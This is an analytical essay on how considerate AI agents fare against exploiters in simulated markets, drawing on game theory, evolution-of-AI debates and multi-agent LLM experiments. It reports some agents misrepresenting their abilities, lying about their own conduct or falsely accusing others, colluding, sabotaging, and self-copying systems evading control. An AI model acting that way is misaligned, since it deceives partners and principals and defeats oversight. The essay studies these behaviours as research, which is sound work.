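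People did worse when a weaker model represented them, but asking their agents to be pleasant did not measurably hurt them. Haiku's results are more likely due to its lower ability, though the two models may also differ in how readily they agree to things, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The sample was small and could have missed a modest effect of instructions. Asking an agent to be pleasant may also not change its goal, since it can be friendly in every message and still refuse to lower its price.

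The people with the weaker agents mostly failed to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. A principal who can't see a loss, whatever its cause, has no reason to replace the agent or complain to whoever benefited.

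Agents can also do badly because they know too little about the people they represent. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person had also ranked ten books, and their agent ordered pairs of books the same way they did 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about people's preferences, not because they traded badly. An agent that gives up its owner's favourite novel for a book the owner will never open looks generous, but it may have wrongly believed that its owner would prefer the new book.

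Anthropic also reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* is an open-source simulation of a market in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. Frontier models could serve customers well in ideal conditions, but they did worse as the market grew. Their failures included being manipulated and favouring businesses that responded quickly, so a business could win a sale by answering first, even if a slower rival had a better offer.

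In experiments with 100 customer agents and 300 restaurant agents, Microsoft found that GPT-5 came close to the best possible outcome for customers when search was perfect. Showing most models more options, however, made customers worse off. Claude Sonnet 4's customer welfare score fell from 1,800 to 600 as the number of search results rose from 3 to 100. An agent that struggles to compare a hundred offers will do worse with a longer list even if it cares only about its customer. Concern for the restaurants would not explain the drop, because a longer list does not make their owners more deserving.

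### Friendly negotiators and free help

Researchers at MIT ran a contest in which entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then played more than 180,000 negotiations. Warmer agents were more likely to reach deals. The most ruthless agents did not do best overall, though they should have if considerate agents usually lost to hard ones.

A hard bargainer gets nothing from a negotiation that breaks down. Suppose one agent takes 60 of 100 points but reaches a deal only 60% of the time, while another settles for 45 and reaches a deal 90% of the time. The first averages 36 points and the second 40.5, so the second does better even if it doesn't care about its partners. Warmth in the competition was a negotiating style, so its success doesn't show that agents with a positive caring coefficient would have won. It does suggest that developers don't need to make an agent hostile to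 prevent exploitation.

Groups of agents also have problems when no agent is too generous. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents in a setting where helping another agent had no downside for the helper, and some models still withheld help.

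An agent with any positive caring coefficient should help another agent when it loses nothing by doing so. Models that withheld such help either gave no weight to the other agents or did not understand the situation. A very small coefficient would be enough to make the first kind of model help, and would still leave it hard to exploit with exaggerated claims.

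## Selection pressure against considerate dispositions

Even a small caring coefficient can disappear if agents without one earn slightly more and people copy whichever agents earn most. Exploiters then take points from considerate agents and also replace them. This selection pressure can come from evolution, training or market choice.

### The replicator equation

The standard model of selection is the replicator equation. Suppose that a fraction p of a large population cooperates, and that cooperators earn f_C on average while defectors earn f_D. The fraction then changes at the rate

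dp/dt = p(1 − p)(f_C − f_D)

In a donation game, a cooperator gives up 1 point so that its partner gains 3, and a defector gives nothing. If partners meet at random and a fraction p of the population cooperates, everyone receives 3p points on average, but only cooperators give up a point. Cooperators therefore average 1 point less than defectors, and selection reduces their share from any starting point below 100%. The population's average payoff falls with them, from 1.8 when nine in ten cooperate to 0.2 when one in ten does. Selection can lower this average because it favors whichever strategy earns more than the other.

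The result changes if agents tend to meet their own type, which biologists call assortment. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A cooperator receives 3[r + (1 − r)p] and a defector 3(1 − r)p. The cooperator also loses 1 point by helping, so its net advantage is 3r − 1, and cooperation spreads if r is above 1/3. In general, r has to exceed the donor's loss divided by the recipient's gain. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule when r measures how closely the partners are related.

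With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the difference is 3r − 1 − (1 − r)p, so cooperators do worse relative to defectors as they become more common. They can spread when rare if r is above 1/3, but they take over completely only if r is above 1/2. At r = 0.4, they level off at a third of the population.

### When partners can see concern

The replicator equation above models selection on actions. In the indirect evolutionary approach, selection acts on preferences instead. Players choose whatever they prefer, but only their material payoffs, such as points or money, determine how far their preferences spread. The enjoyment a player gets from helping doesn't count, so concern for others survives only if it leads to materially good outcomes for that player.

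Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this approach in 1992. They showed that a taste for reciprocity can survive when players know each other's preferences, because others adjust their behaviour towards someone they expect to reciprocate.

In 1998, Helmut Bester and Güth applied the approach to altruism. In their type of game, two players each choose a level of effort. A player who chooses x while the partner chooses y earns, for example, x(6 + ky − x). If k is positive, each player's effort makes the other's more productive, as when two people build something together. If k is negative, they get in each other's way, like two firms selling to the same customers. The table gives the material payoff of a player whose partner is selfish. The concerned player gives the partner's payoff a third of the weight of its own:

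| Player | k = 0.5 | k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 16.00 | 5.76 |
| Concerned, but the partner doesn't know | 15.89 | 5.72 |
| Concerned, and the partner knows | 16.07 | 5.65 |

In both games, hidden concern lowers the player's payoff, because the player departs from its own best choice and the partner does nothing differently. Visible concern helps when k is positive. The selfish partner expects more effort from a concerned player, so it works harder itself, and this more than makes up for what the concerned player gives away. When k is negative, the partner expects a concerned player to hold back, so it expands, which leaves the concerned player worse off than if its concern were hidden.

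Bester and Güth concluded that altruism can be stable when efforts reinforce each other, and selfishness when they conflict. With these payoffs, the stable caring coefficient is k/(2 − k), or 1/3 when k is 0.5. Two players with that coefficient earn 16.88 each, while a selfish newcomer who meets one of them earns 16.74. Bester and Güth considered only selfish and altruistic players, but if players can also be spiteful, the same formula gives a coefficient of −0.2 when k is −0.5.

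Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in 2007 that in almost every game of the kind they studied, and for almost every way a player's goals could depart from its material payoff, some departure of that kind benefits the player by changing how others act. Selection therefore doesn't lead to a population of pure payoff maximisers. This is a strong objection to the claim that selection always produces selfishness, but it doesn't show that selection favours kindness in particular, because the beneficial departure may be spite or overconfidence.

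The prisoner's dilemma is one of the exceptions. A selfish partner defects regardless of what it knows about the other player, so an unconditional cooperator gains nothing by making its concern visible.

### When partners cannot see concern

In a 2007 paper, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya compared visible and hidden preferences among players who meet at random in a large population. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient, meaning that the population couldn't earn more by behaving differently. For example, in a population of defectors who earn 1 point each, a few newcomers who prefer to cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else would earn 1 point with defectors and 3 with each other, so they would spread.

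If preferences are hidden, the newcomers can't recognize each other. A stable outcome then has to be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, in which nobody could earn more by changing only their own action. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. Dekel and colleagues also found that even a small chance of seeing a partner's preferences can destabilize some inefficient equilibria.

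Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden but let similar types meet more often than chance would bring them together. They found that selection leads to players who maximise

(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

where π(x, y) is the material payoff from choosing x when the partner chooses y. The second term is what the player would earn if the partner made the same choice. The number κ is the player's degree of morality. At 0, the player is *homo oeconomicus*, who maximises only its own payoff. At 1, it is *homo kantiensis*, who does what would be best if everyone did likewise. Those in between are *homo moralis*.

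The stable value of κ equals the degree of assortment. In the donation game, cooperating instead of defecting lowers the payoff in the first term by 1 point and raises the payoff in the second by 2. Homo moralis therefore cooperates if 2κ is greater than 1 − κ, or κ is above 1/3, which is the same threshold as for r. If partners meet at random, the stable κ is 0, so hidden concern disappears.

Homo moralis can be as easy to exploit as a considerate agent, although it isn't one in the usual sense because the formula doesn't include the partner's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with κ above 1/2 cooperates even with a partner it knows will defect. It does well only because a population with that much assortment rarely pairs it with a defector.

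*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main result and a way to repair the result. It also shows that the result fails if players can randomise or settle into different roles. When players can randomise, any stable preference produces the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. This suggests that assortment can protect concern for others as well as a sense of duty, although the theory does not establish which of them selection should produce.

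### Hendrycks's argument about AI systems

AI systems face selection at several stages. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns more reward. In Piche and colleagues' games, ordinary reinforcement learning made language models greedy. Developers then choose which models to release, and customers choose which to keep using.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that these choices add up to natural selection. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems vary because people customise them for different uses. New versions resemble old ones because developers build on them, and some versions spread more because users adopt them more widely.

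Hendrycks then argues that selfish systems will spread fastest. For example, he compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can and can also break the law when nobody would notice, so he expects it to do better. Companies that see this will copy the second agent or fall behind. A careful developer can't stop the process alone, because less careful ones will build the agents that win. AI generations could also be so short that the population changes much faster than any biological species.

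Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps a system's own information spread, often at others' expense, whatever the system's motives. An AI system that leaves a worker jobless may therefore count as selfish even if it didn't intend to. But a system also spreads if people copy it because it treats them well. To reach his conclusion, Hendrycks has to show that such systems lose to less considerate ones.

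The example about breaking the law also assumes that nobody responds to an agent's extra freedom. In Bester and Güth's game, a concerned player gains when its partner knows it will work harder than a selfish player would. Similarly, a supplier that can inspect an agent's instructions may refuse to deal with one that will cheat when unobserved. If nobody can inspect the instructions, Hendrycks's argument is much stronger.

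### Designers and customers as breeders

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions, yet many breeds became gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Which traits spread depends on who is selecting and what they want. They accept that blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses what survives, tends to produce selfish creatures, but argue that developers, regulators and customers select AI systems deliberately and can select against selfishness.

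They add that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed its security failures and led to expensive settlements. Regulation and better engineering also made flying safer, so we can't tell from aviation what customer choice would have achieved alone.

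The comparison with aviation works best when an AI system's customers are also its potential victims. A passenger suffers in a crash, but someone who hires a negotiating agent doesn't suffer when it deceives the other side. Suppose the agent's lies earn its owner $5 per deal and cost the other party $8. The owner benefits from keeping it, although the two parties together lose $3. Customers will want agents that are considerate to them, but they may not want to pay for consideration towards anyone else. Some will still prefer warmer agents, which reached more deals in the MIT negotiation contest, but an agent can act warmly without caring about the other party.

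Customers can also only select for what they notice. In Project Deal, most participants didn't notice that a weaker model had got them worse prices. They would be even less likely to notice how their agent had treated a stranger.

Boudry and Friederich accept that deliberate selection can produce unsafe AI systems, since armies may select for lethality, just as some people breed fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that systems reproducing without human supervision could become selfish and dangerous.

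In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. They consider ecosystem scenarios closer than Boudry does. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objection that hobbyists and competitors can cheaply copy and modify open models, so nobody controls selection centrally. Müller and colleagues add that a company may select for docility, but platforms may later select for engagement or for evading filters.

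Boudry answers that medieval farmers also bred crops without central control, and that a platform selecting for engagement is still a breeder with a human purpose. Breeders with varied aims may make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish. This is a convincing reply to the claim that AI evolution is already blind, but selection by humans gives considerate agents little protection. A company that deliberately picks the agent that gets the lowest prices from suppliers can remove concern for suppliers as effectively as blind selection would.

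In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) also doubt that breeders can select reliably. As AI systems become more complex, developers must judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They and Boudry agree that imperfect attempts to eliminate self-copying systems would favour those that are best at evading control. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want absolute and centralised human control over AI reproduction. Boudry thinks the danger is less imminent but agrees that people should prevent AI systems from copying themselves freely.

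### Copies that meet each other

Another reply to Hendrycks is that copies of the same model will often deal with each other. Suppose one developer supplies a share s of all agents, agents meet at random to play the donation game, and everyone else's agents defect. If the developer makes all its agents cooperate, each gives up 1 point and receives 3s on average. Each therefore nets 3s − 1, compared with 0 if they all defected, so the developer's customers benefit if s is above 1/3.

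At a share of 40%, the developer's agents earn 0.2 points per meeting, while its rivals' agents, which accept help but give none, earn 1.2. Customers who compare agents will switch to a rival. If this reduces the developer's share to 30%, its agents earn −0.1 and would do better to defect. A large share gives a developer a reason to build cooperative agents, but it doesn't stop exploiters from taking its customers.

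The developer can prevent this by having its agents cooperate only with copies of themselves. With a 40% share, its agents then earn 0.8 and the rivals' agents earn 0. The copies need a reliable way to recognise each other, because a rival's agent would gain by posing as a copy. Claude agents in Guo and colleagues' orchard game likewise gave up their restraint in a mixed team.

Favouring copies is a narrow kind of consideration that doesn't protect people or other companies' agents. It could harm them, for example if sellers' agents that recognise each other keep prices high.

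### Evolving populations of language models

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether generosity survives among language-model agents over ten generations. Each generation had 12 agents, which started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. In each round, one agent in a pair, the donor, could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. Agents never met the same partner twice, but donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round and some of what the recipient's earlier partners had given.

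The instructions told every agent that it should collect as many units as possible and that the best half would survive. The richest half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote modified versions for themselves.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. GPT-4o's average wealth declined over the generations in all five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting improvement, and several of its runs improved before cooperation collapsed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three runs and failed in two. In Claude's three successful runs, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs a certain amount of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish this.

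The surviving strategies were partly conditional. One tenth-generation Claude agent planned to start by giving 62% of its units and to give less to anyone who had just given under 24%. A GPT-4o agent from the same generation planned to start by giving 6%. Under the Claude agent's rule, a recipient that had given only 6% would still get about 29% of the donor's units. Such leniency could put an agent at a disadvantage in a mixed population, but Vallinder and Hughes never tested a mixed population because all the agents in a run used the same model.

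Selection may also explain only part of the change. The more generous agents survived more often in six generations of Claude's best run, but in only two of GPT-4o's. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models may therefore have shifted the strategies in these directions simply by rewriting them.

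The researchers also let donors punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of theirs. Claude groups became somewhat richer on average, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini groups punished in 14.29% of encounters and became much poorer.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, separated the effects of selection from the effects of rewriting agents' instructions. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with different instructions answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. When an agent ran out of money, a new agent replaced it, with instructions the model adapted from those of profitable agents. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for each token they produced. In a third condition, the researchers removed agents at random. The agents never learned how they earned money or whether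 their answers were right.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points even when removal was random. That rise wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, but rewriting may have contributed much of the 57-point gain in the market with fines. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed although nobody had rewarded wrong answers. Careful work took more tokens, so agents with instructions such as "Do not write a single word" survived.

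Concern for others could disappear in the same way. An agent uses extra tokens when it checks whether its work will harm someone, so a market that charges for tokens may select against checking even if every customer would prefer agents that check. Pilgrim and colleagues did not include a game in which agents could help or exploit each other, so this is a conjecture.

In two recent experiments, competition changed agents for the worse. In a bidding contest by Ying and colleagues (2026), agents that rewrote their own instructions began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. El and Zou (2025) found that models trained to win an audience's approval also behaved more harmfully, which counts against relying on customers to select trustworthy agents. The agents changed by revising themselves in the first experiment and through training in the second, and neither experiment removed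 unsuccessful agents and copied successful ones.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested help more directly, though also without an evolving population. Each agent had to choose an option without knowing which one was unsafe. Its partner could find out and warn it, but only by paying a fee and giving up a reward. Malenfant automatically optimized the instructions of one model, Muse Spark 1.1, for a score that combined individual and team results. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which agents paid to find out which option was unsafe fell from 51% to 0.3%.

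Optimising for results had replaced helpful effort with a shortcut. The agents had learned that the option with the highest stated value was always the unsafe one, so they no longer needed warnings. Team success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

In another test, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour and varied how much of the team's reward the helper received. Claude Fable 5 paid to look in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff but raised the team's, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%, although both had correctly worked out which choice gave them the higher payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol never looked when doing so lowered its own payoff only slightly. Fable was less helpful in the full game with an unscripted partner, where it stopped looking entirely at the highest fee. In the scripted test, a developer who selected agents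 by individual payoff would choose Sol over Fable, while one who selected by team payoff would choose Fable.

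## Reputation, contracts and limits on generosity

Selection works against considerate agents only while others gain by exploiting them. Outside rules can remove that gain, even when a considerate agent has never met its partner and could not judge the partner correctly by itself.

### Reputation and gossip

Tit-for-tat does not work among strangers, because a partner who takes help and leaves never meets the helper again. Under indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have helped others, so a defector loses the help of agents it has never met.

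Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, calculated when this makes helping worthwhile for a selfish agent. In their game, a donor can give up c points so that a stranger gains b. Donors become recipients in the next round, and no pair meets twice. If everyone helps only those who have never defected, a donor who keeps helping expects

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

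where γ discounts later rounds. A donor who defects saves c but gets no help afterwards, for a total of 0. Helping is therefore better if γ is above c/b, or 0.2 when c is 1 and b is 5. This assumes that everyone hears about every defection and that nobody knows which round is last.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether gossip could spread the news among language models. In their system, called ALIGN, each recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Nine agents played 36 encounters, one for each possible pair, with c = 1, b = 5 and γ = 0.99. The instructions told every agent to care only about its own payoff. The table shows how often donors helped:

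| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, donors also report on themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% | 0% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 15% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
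| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 71% |

Gossip made selfish agents helpful, but mostly when helping served their own interests. When the agents knew which round was last, most stopped helping altogether. When the researchers lowered γ to 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, the reasoning version of DeepSeek also stopped helping. GPT-4o mini helped every time even then, which suggests that it was not calculating what would benefit it.

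The last column covers runs in which donors could lie about what they had done. In those runs, Qwen agents never helped, and they reported their own conduct truthfully only 36% of the time. One agent reasoned that it could defect, claim to have cooperated and leave later partners unsure whom to believe. Each average comes from five runs, and some are imprecise, such as Qwen's 69%, which has a standard error of 24 points.

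Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always defected and posted nothing. The others helped it less and less as reports of its conduct accumulated. In a harder test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted the false accusations. This comparison doesn't measure how much the ordinary agents lost because of the attackers. Ordinary agents also spread falsehoods when there were no attackers. For example, after a donor helped a Qwen recipient, the recipient publicly condemned the donor and advised others to stop helping it.

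A considerate agent that helps everyone regardless of reputation weakens this protection for others. If a share u of the community does so, then over two rounds with little discounting, a defector earns ub and a cooperator earns b − c. The defector does better when u is above 1 − c/b. With c = 1, that means more than 80% of the community if b = 5, but only more than a third if b = 1.5. Game theorists call these unconditionally generous agents second-order free riders, because they leave the punishment of defectors to others.

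Reputation also gives exploiters a new way to threaten agents. A customer can demand a refund and threaten to post a damaging review if the agent refuses. The review may hurt the agent's principal even if it is false.

### Contracts and mediators

A contract can make defection unprofitable in a single meeting. In game theory, it is an agreement to transfer payoffs between the players depending on what they do. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both players agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay that cooperator 2.5 points:

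| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns more whatever the other player does, so even two selfish players will cooperate. The payment has to be more than 2 points because a player would otherwise gain 2 by defecting on a cooperator. A considerate player who would have cooperated anyway gets 2.5 points from a defector instead of 0.

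Both players have to accept the contract before it takes effect. The economists Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005 that cooperation fails in this game if each player can only commit to payments unilaterally. Someone must also be able to observe the moves and enforce the payment. The payoffs must be transferable too, unlike the sentimental value of an heirloom, which an owner can't pass on by handing it over.

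A contract that prevents defection can still have exploitative terms. A selfish player could demand a transfer of 1.5 points from the other player whenever both cooperate, leaving the selfish player with 4.5 points and the other with 1.5. If the contract also penalizes defection heavily enough, cooperating is still each player's best choice. A considerate player may sign because 1.5 points is better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, and because it also values the other player's gain.

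A mediator is a trusted third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. Its plan is public. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that player:

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate directly** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect directly** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

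Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better by 2 points if the other player delegates too. It requires no payments or debt collection. But this mediator sees only who has delegated, so it also defects on a considerate player who cooperates directly. That player gets 0 instead of the 3 they would have got by delegating. A mediator that could see direct moves before acting could defect only on defectors.

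### Comparing the mechanisms in language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared these mechanisms using six language models and four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Every model had instructions to maximise its own points. For mediators and contracts, each player proposed a design, the players voted, and they then played under the winning proposal. In the scores below, 0 is what everyone would earn by defecting and 1 is what everyone would earn by cooperating. The last column gives the score after a simulated process of selection in which better-scoring models became more common:

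| Mechanism | Average across all pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of partners' partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o scored −0.13, less than it would have if everyone had defected, and was eliminated by selection. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection raised scores almost to the maximum. This is good evidence that outside rules can reverse selection pressure against cooperation. But selection was limited to six existing models, none built to find loopholes in the rules.

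Reputation did much worse here than in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The models were less willing to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record at all. The results may differ because Zhu and colleagues' agents read verbal judgements and met only agents running on the same model, whereas Tewolde and colleagues' agents read lists of past moves and met a mixture of models. More detailed records made cooperation slightly rarer. This is a problem for reputation systems, because an agent can't tell a selfish refusal from a justified one without knowing whom its partner refused to help.

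Contracts protected some cooperative models better than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56 with contracts, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned under universal cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" here. Claude's score varied a lot between games, and it rose to 0.80 after selection removed most of the occasional defectors.

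In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, but everyone defecting and rejecting every contract remains a stable outcome. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that the mechanisms can help agents collude against outsiders. For example, two sellers' agents could use a contract to punish whichever one lowers its price.

### Agents that read each other's code

The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004 that players submit programs that can read each other's code before choosing a move. In a program equilibrium, neither player can do better by submitting a different program. In the simplest example, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. The two copies cooperate even if they meet only once, and no other program can exploit them. But adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, as *Parametric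 Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced copy-matching with proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. No program can exploit FairBot if FairBot's system of logic proves only true statements.

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Both programs therefore find the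 proof and cooperate. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), this works even if the programs are written in different programming languages, because they reason about each other's behaviour, not syntax.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues considered this a waste and designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues defended this by comparing unconditional cooperators to a cold virus, which nobody feels obliged to repay for staying mild. They added that someone who cared about viruses as much as about friends would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. A considerate agent cares about its partner, so FairBot suits it better.

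Neural networks don't fit this scheme well. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to use them to prove that the model will cooperate. Its owner may refuse to disclose them, or disclose one model and run another. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial, and say that the proofs might take impossibly long to find.

A language model can instead write a short program to play for it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could understand such programs. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Models also wrote programs and revised them after seeing their opponent's earlier code. Those told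 to deceive did not earn substantially more than their opponents. These protections cover only what the program controls, so a model could submit a cooperative program for one deal and take advantage of its partner in the next, where no program binds it.

### Caps, proof and referral

The principal can also limit what an agent may give away. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that training models to be "naively prosocial" is often not enough, because a customer-service agent should not bend the returns policy for an unusually persistent caller. With a fixed cap, a caller who has reached the limit gains nothing more by persisting.

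Suppose an agent deals with 100 people on behalf of its principal. Eighty need help that uses 5 points each, and ten need help that uses 60. The other ten are exploiters who would each persuade the agent to give them 200 points. A cap of 20 points per person reduces the exploiters' total take from 2,000 points to 200. Even if all 100 were exploiters, the agent could lose no more than 2,000.

The eighty people with small needs still get their help, but the ten with large needs may get nothing, because partial help can be as useless as a third of a wheelchair ramp. If full help would be worth 180 points to each of them, refusing it forgoes a net benefit of 120 points each, or 1,200 in total. The cap saves 1,800 points from exploiters, so it is still worthwhile if the exploiters' gains count for nothing. But if they would have taken only 100 each, it saves 800 and does more harm than good. A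 cap of 60 would help everyone here and lose 400 more points to exploiters than a cap of 20, but it would still be too low for someone who needed 70.

Requiring proof separates honest claims from false ones better than a cap does, but checking takes effort. If a perfect check uses up 4 points, it is worthwhile for a 60-point request when more than one claim in 15 is false, but for a 5-point request only when more than four in five are. So it makes sense to grant small requests on trust and check large ones. The evidence should come from a source the claimant doesn't control, since the shop agents in Project Vend accepted forged company documents. Some honest people will fail the check, such as a student with a real allergy but no medical certificate.

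An agent may also stop checking if checks lower its own score. In the full version of Malenfant's game, GPT-5.6 Sol was charged a fee to look up the fact its partner needed. It looked the fact up 99% of the time when the fee was 0.15, and 4% of the time when the fee was 0.40. A principal that wants careful checks should not deduct the fee for them from the score it uses to judge the agent.

The agent can refer requests above the cap to a person. In the example, 20 of the 100 requests would need review. If each review takes time worth 5 points, the reviews take 100 points in total and can restore the 1,200 points of benefit that the cap would have denied. If the reviewer wrongly approves two of the ten false claims, the principal loses another 360 points, but referral is still better than the cap alone. The cap has to apply to each person's running total, or an exploiter will split a 200-point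 request into ten requests for 20.

A second AI agent is a poor substitute for a human reviewer if it shares the first one's weaknesses, as the AI manager in Project Vend did. But *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper on markets where AI agents trade with each other, warns that real-time human oversight will often be impossible because such agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. It recommends setting up guardrails in advance.

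### Identity and market rules

A cap per partner, a bad reputation and a running total all fail if an exploiter can come back under another name. With ten names, it can take 200 points from an agent that gives each partner at most 20. A marketplace could require every agent to carry a credential that identifies the person or company responsible for it. All of an owner's agents would then share one cap and one record, which would also limit the influence an owner can gain by running copies.

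Where full identification is impractical, the marketplace can charge a fee or require a deposit for each new name. A 25-point fee would deter people from registering just to collect 20 points, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too. With a deposit, they would get their points back. If the marketplace detects one fraud in four and keeps the deposit when it does, the deposit must exceed 80 points to deter someone who expects to gain 20. A poor but honest user may find it hard to tie up that much.

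Identification also makes a false accusation harder to escape. Zhu and colleagues warn that reputation systems raise privacy and defamation problems, and that people could use them to exclude others unfairly. An owner whose agents all share one record needs a way to challenge its entries, and someone other than the accuser has to decide the challenge.

*Virtual Agent Economies* also proposes controlling an agent market's permeability, meaning how far events in the market can affect the human economy. For instance, a marketplace could hold large payments for a day before they reach a bank account, so that a principal would have time to cancel a transfer if an exploiter had persuaded their agent to send money. Someone with an urgent need would also have to wait, unless a person could approve an exception.
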